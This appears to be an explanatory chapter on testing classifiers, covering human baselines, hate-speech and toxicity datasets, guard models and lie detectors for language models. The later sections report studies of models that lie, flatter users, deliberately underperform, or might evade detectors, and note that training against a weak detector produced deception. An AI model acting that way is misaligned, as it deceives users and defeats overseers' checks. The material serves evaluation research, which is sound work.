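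People were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 10% higher on ImageNetV2. Only the newest models at the time matched the best person overall. Those models are now out of date, and on some of LAION-C's distortions, the best model is far more accurate than people.

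The human result can be reconciled with the evidence that ImageNetV2's images are harder than its creators intended, because the two rest on different measurements. Selection frequency measures how often ordinary annotators accept one proposed label, while Shankar and colleagues tested trained people and labelled all the classes in each image. Someone who has studied the classes may still recognise an image that is a less obvious example of its class.

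People should take both the old and the new test, so that the tester can compare their drop in accuracy with the classifier's. Suppose the old test was collected by day and the new one at night. People's accuracy falls from 96% to 90%, and the classifier's falls from 90% to 74%. The classifier lost 16 percentage points and people lost 6, but they started from different levels. On the probit scale, the classifier's drop is 0.64 and people's is 0.47, so the classifier's drop is about 1.4 times as large, compared with 2.7 times in percentage points.

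People who take the test for comparison with the classifier should see only what the classifier sees. If biologists labelled a blurred frame by looking at the whole sequence, other biologists should take the test with the single frame. Their training, the time limits and the number of people tested also matter. For AI-generated media, a human score shows how well people judge without help, and a detector may be able to do much better.

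Human scores can also show which conditions are difficult. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people's accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures. Halving the contrast made a detectable difference, but some mild distortions didn't. A classifier that fails on a distortion that barely affects people's accuracy has a different problem from one that fails where people also struggle.

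### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to recalculate the score for their own circumstances. A report of results should state:

- **The population and condition.** Include the sources, dates, classes and comparison set, and say which parts of the plan changed after collection began.
- **The selection method.** Give the selection probabilities, or say that there are none and that the score isn't a failure rate. Name any model that helped to choose the examples.
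- **The counts.** Give the number of examples, errors and exclusions for each class, and the number of independent groups, such as cameras or writers.
- **The scoring rule.** Include the decision threshold, the treatment of images with several right answers, and the exact version of the classifier.
- **The scores.** Give the old and new accuracies and their difference, each with an interval. If the report claims effective robustness, it should list the classifiers used to draw the line and the scale used to fit it.
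- **The label checks.** Say who labelled the examples, how often they agreed and how people scored on the same task.
- **The contamination checks.** Describe the search for copies and its results, including any training data that nobody could search.

For unknown classes, the report should include a dataset that was not used to set up the detector. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) studied detectors tuned on examples of unknown inputs. Most of the apparent improvement from this tuning disappeared on a different collection of unknown inputs, because the detectors had largely learned to recognise the first collection.

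With 900 independent pictures in each set, a wildlife result might read: "The classifier identified 74% of night pictures and 86% of daytime pictures from the same 40 cameras, a difference of 12 points, plus or minus 3.7. Both sets were random samples with matched species counts. We left out 60 night pictures and 12 daytime pictures that two biologists could not identify."

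## Testing safety classifiers when true labels are scarce

A safety classifier flags hateful or harmful text, or signs that an AI model is deceiving someone. Testing one takes the same steps as testing a wildlife classifier, but harmful examples are rare and often deliberately hidden, and reading them can distress annotators. Reasonable people also disagree about what counts as hateful, and users change what they write once a filter is in place.

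Missed cases are hard to count when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages, and moderators confirm that 600 of the flagged messages are harmful. A tester labels a random 500 of the other 99,000 and finds one harmful message. That implies about 200 misses, so the filter caught roughly 75% of the harmful messages. But one case in 500 is compatible with anywhere from 5 to 1,100 misses, so the filter could have caught as little as 35% or as much as 99%.

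### Four rounds of hate speech

A keyword search finds more hateful text, but it over-represents hate that uses the chosen words. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) instead used adversarial collection against a hate-speech classifier.

The researchers trained their first model on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries. Only 22% of the entries were labeled hateful or toxic, though Kiela and colleagues describe the full set as 470,000 "hateful and abusive statements". A team of 20 trained analysts then wrote about 10,000 new entries in each of four rounds, and the researchers retrained the model after each round.

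| Round | Task | Model's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Write anything that might fool the model | 54.7% |
| 2 | Work from a list of difficult kinds of hateful and harmless text | 34.3% |
| 3 | Write entries inspired by real hateful content online | 27.8% |
| 4 | Do the same, with each analyst focusing on one targeted group | 27.7% |

From the second round on, analysts made half the entries by slightly editing other entries to reverse the correct label, for example by replacing a targeted group with "the local council". These edits test whether the model responds to the attack or just to the words around it. The analysts made them without seeing the model's answers, so the later error rates aren't directly comparable with the first round's.

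The analysts also became more skilled, which could hide improvements in the model. But some of the first model's errors may reflect different definitions of hate in the 11 datasets. Comparing the models on the same test set is safer. On the fourth round's test set, the first model had a macro F1 of 61 out of 100 and the last had 76.

The last model also did better than the first on HateCheck (95% versus 60%), a separate set of examples written to test for known weaknesses. But the second round's list of difficult cases covered similar weaknesses, so HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test.

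With only 20 writers, a model can learn the writers' individual habits. In the second round, the model did well on test entries by people who had also written training entries, and substantially worse on entries by people who hadn't. About half of each final test set therefore came from analysts whose work was not in the training data.

Agreement between the analysts also fell. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, went from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. One likely reason is that subtle hostility, which people tend to disagree about, rose from 15% to 29% of the hateful entries.

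Adding annotators won't settle a disagreement about what the rule should be. Vidgen and colleagues' guidelines, for example, didn't count abuse of men or white people as hate, but another site's policy might. The test therefore measures agreement with a particular policy, and the tester should publish that policy with the results.

### Written examples and real conversations

People who write test examples may not write as real users do. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled real messages sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in 2023. The final set has 10,166 messages, 7.1% of them toxic. At that rate, finding 500 toxic messages would mean checking about 7,000 random ones.

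The moderation tools of the time did badly on these messages.

| Classifier | Toxic messages caught | Flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |

HateBERT caught the largest number of harmful messages, but its flags were no more accurate than flagging messages at random. Much of the older training data came from social media, where people state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions.

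Lin and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on different datasets. Training on six older datasets combined gave an F1 of 42.7, while training on half of ToxicChat gave 72.1 on the other half. Some of that advantage comes from the two halves sharing annotators and a source. But the best of the older datasets was ConvAbuse, which also consists of chatbot conversations. Training on it alone gave 51.6, more than training on all six, so matching the type of text seems to matter more than adding data.

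To save work, the researchers treated 4,668 messages with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them. In a trial, this rule missed only one of 48 toxic messages, but with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. They then scored the classifiers only on the messages people had read, so toxic messages that Perspective had scored very low couldn't count against it. Reading a random sample of the skipped messages would have shown how much this affected the results.

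### Guard models on new prompts

Many chatbots now have a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Developers often test guard models on the same public collections. One is ToxicChat, which *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses to compare a new guard model with others. Because of this reuse, ToxicChat was fresh data in 2023 but may no longer be new to current models.

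Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The table shows four of them. Its last two columns are calculated from Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, with ranges that allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts, but its scores match these totals.)

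| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. The drop comes almost entirely from the new set having a smaller share of harmless prompts (7%, compared with about 38% in the public set), because this model labels most prompts safe. Qwen3Guard-8B was much worse at detecting harmful prompts in the new set, where it caught only about a third of them, compared with about 90% in the public set.

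The models could have memorised the public prompts, or the new prompts could be harder; either would explain that drop. Young wrote the new prompts in a less explicit style and acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. A better test would add new prompts in the same style as the public ones. A model that had memorised the public prompts would do worse on these too, while a model that only struggled with the less explicit style would not. The test would also include harmless prompts in both styles, to check that the models aren't flagging prompts for their style alone.

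*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap. One detector scored an F1 of 1.0 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and 0 on 200 prompts published after its release. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the two sets may test different tasks. Attempts to override a chatbot's instructions differ from plainly worded harmful requests, and a detector built to catch one may be right to ignore the other. The 200 prompts also come from a collection that Young counted as public, so whether a set is fresh depends on the classifier being tested.

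### When a false statement is a lie

Labels are even harder to get for deception detectors, which try to tell when a language model is lying or misleading someone. A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes is false, so a model that gives a wrong answer may just be mistaken. According to Scale AI, many tests that claim to measure honesty measure accuracy instead. Its own test, MASK, uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else.

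Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that even a contradiction may not be deception. They focus mainly on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct.

Role-play is another problem. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president questions the agent about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. When the researchers asked it what sort of person would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience, and the same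 may be true of a model that treats the prompt as fiction.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it usually kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. With MASK prompts, the same request almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. So in the first case, Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen, and so wasn't lying.

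The paper considers several ways around these problems, including training a known belief into a model and using the model's written reasoning as evidence. It concludes that these can help but none is enough alone, and that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. It doesn't treat the problem as insurmountable, and suggests ruling out role-play, studying how beliefs change with context, and testing models on complex tasks where their actions may contradict their words.

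### Lies trained into a model

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then tried to build better examples by training 13 of their own, including some that treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender.

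The belief was tested indirectly, with tasks whose answers depend on it. French, for example, marks gender in some verb forms, so a translation into French can reveal which gender the model assumes the user to be. On such tasks, the gender models' answers matched the intended belief 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with another.

Detectors that had done well on lies prompted by instructions did much worse on these models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

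| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's internal activity during its answer | 85% | 52% |
| Its internal activity when asked whether it lied | 81% | 65% |
| Its answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Part of the drop came from decision thresholds that no longer suited the data. The first detector's AUC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers.

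A fourth detector, a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, scored 82% on the trained-in lies. But this detector had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples where that reasoning revealed the belief. The problem is partly circular, because a tester needs some way of detecting the belief behind a statement to label it as a lie, so lies that leave no evidence can't enter the test set.

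### True and false answers from the same persona

A detector can also do well by recognising the instructions that produced a lie. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Half were true answers given as an ordinary assistant, and half were false answers given as personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight existing detectors they tested separated the two fairly well.

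The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona instructions. Cooney and colleagues' detector, which works by asking the model whether it lied, fell from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.33, worse than guessing. Answering truthfully now meant disobeying the instructions, and further tests suggested that several detectors had learned to associate truth with obedience.

A new detector, trained partly on true answers that broke instructions, scored 0.98, but it may still depend on other shortcuts. On one of the three models, an older detector passed all the researchers' tests for known shortcuts almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the shared-persona test, so some shortcuts probably remain unidentified.

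The study counts any answer that contradicts the model's usual belief as a lie, including role-play. A low score therefore shows that a detector misses falsehoods, but if Smith and colleagues are right, it may not show that the detector misses deception.

### Kinds of lie absent from training

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. Depending on the setting, models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, denied an ability they had, deliberately did badly at a task, or gave a false account of their reasoning.

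One study trained Gemma 3 models on half the kinds of lie to say whether they had lied, then tested them on all the kinds. Training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds it included, but the AUC on the others was only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. The models seem to have learned the surface form of each lie. For example, training on denials of one ability helped them detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

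A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone. Some of the examples were easy, though, because the instructions explicitly told the model to lie. The labels were also uncertain, and about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with access to the correct answers. A detector could therefore score badly because it disagreed with a wrong label.

### The case for and against artificial lies

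Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. In the more modest one, a detector is one of several tools for finding models that need closer inspection. Even a moderately accurate detector would help, and artificial lies are good enough for comparing detectors and exposing their shortcuts.

Artificial lies are more useful for ruling out bad detectors than for the more ambitious goal of supporting a claim such as "we are at least 95% sure that this model has no hidden goal". They are weak evidence for such a claim because a highly capable model with a goal of its own might deceive people in a different way. It might also try to evade the detector, which none of these three test sets required models to do.

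The target can also change in response to the detector. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, found that training with an accurate detector produced mostly honest models, while training with a poor one led to deception in over 80% of responses. If developers use a detector in training, they need to test it again on the resulting model, preferably alongside a second detector not used in training. Moderation filters similarly need regular new samples because users learn what gets through.

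### Protecting annotators and restricting access

Vidgen and colleagues kept their team small partly to train annotators properly and protect their welfare. They paid £16 an hour, including for training and meetings, which was nearly 50% above the local living wage. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves instead of hiring online workers, because the messages might contain personal information. Annotators knew beforehand that they would see toxic text, and the researchers removed the personal details they found.

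Other projects can also limit the hours each annotator spends on the worst material, let annotators refuse particular topics without losing pay, and give them someone to talk to. Showing each item to fewer people reduces exposure but makes the labels less reliable. One compromise is to start with two annotators per item and add others only when the first two disagree.

Publishing a test set lets others check the results, but it can help people evade filters. Vidgen and colleagues released their data and models, judging that the benefits outweighed a small risk of misuse. Lin and colleagues planned to put ToxicChat behind an access form. Young withheld the new prompt templates and, before publication, notified the organisations using the guard models. Withholding the templates limits misuse but makes it harder for others to check whether the prompts were fair.

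A tester can often publish the labelling policy, the counts and the scores for each category while keeping the most hazardous examples private. Independent researchers could apply to see those examples, or the tester could run the researchers' classifiers on them and return only the scores. Keeping the examples private also makes them less likely to leak into training data.
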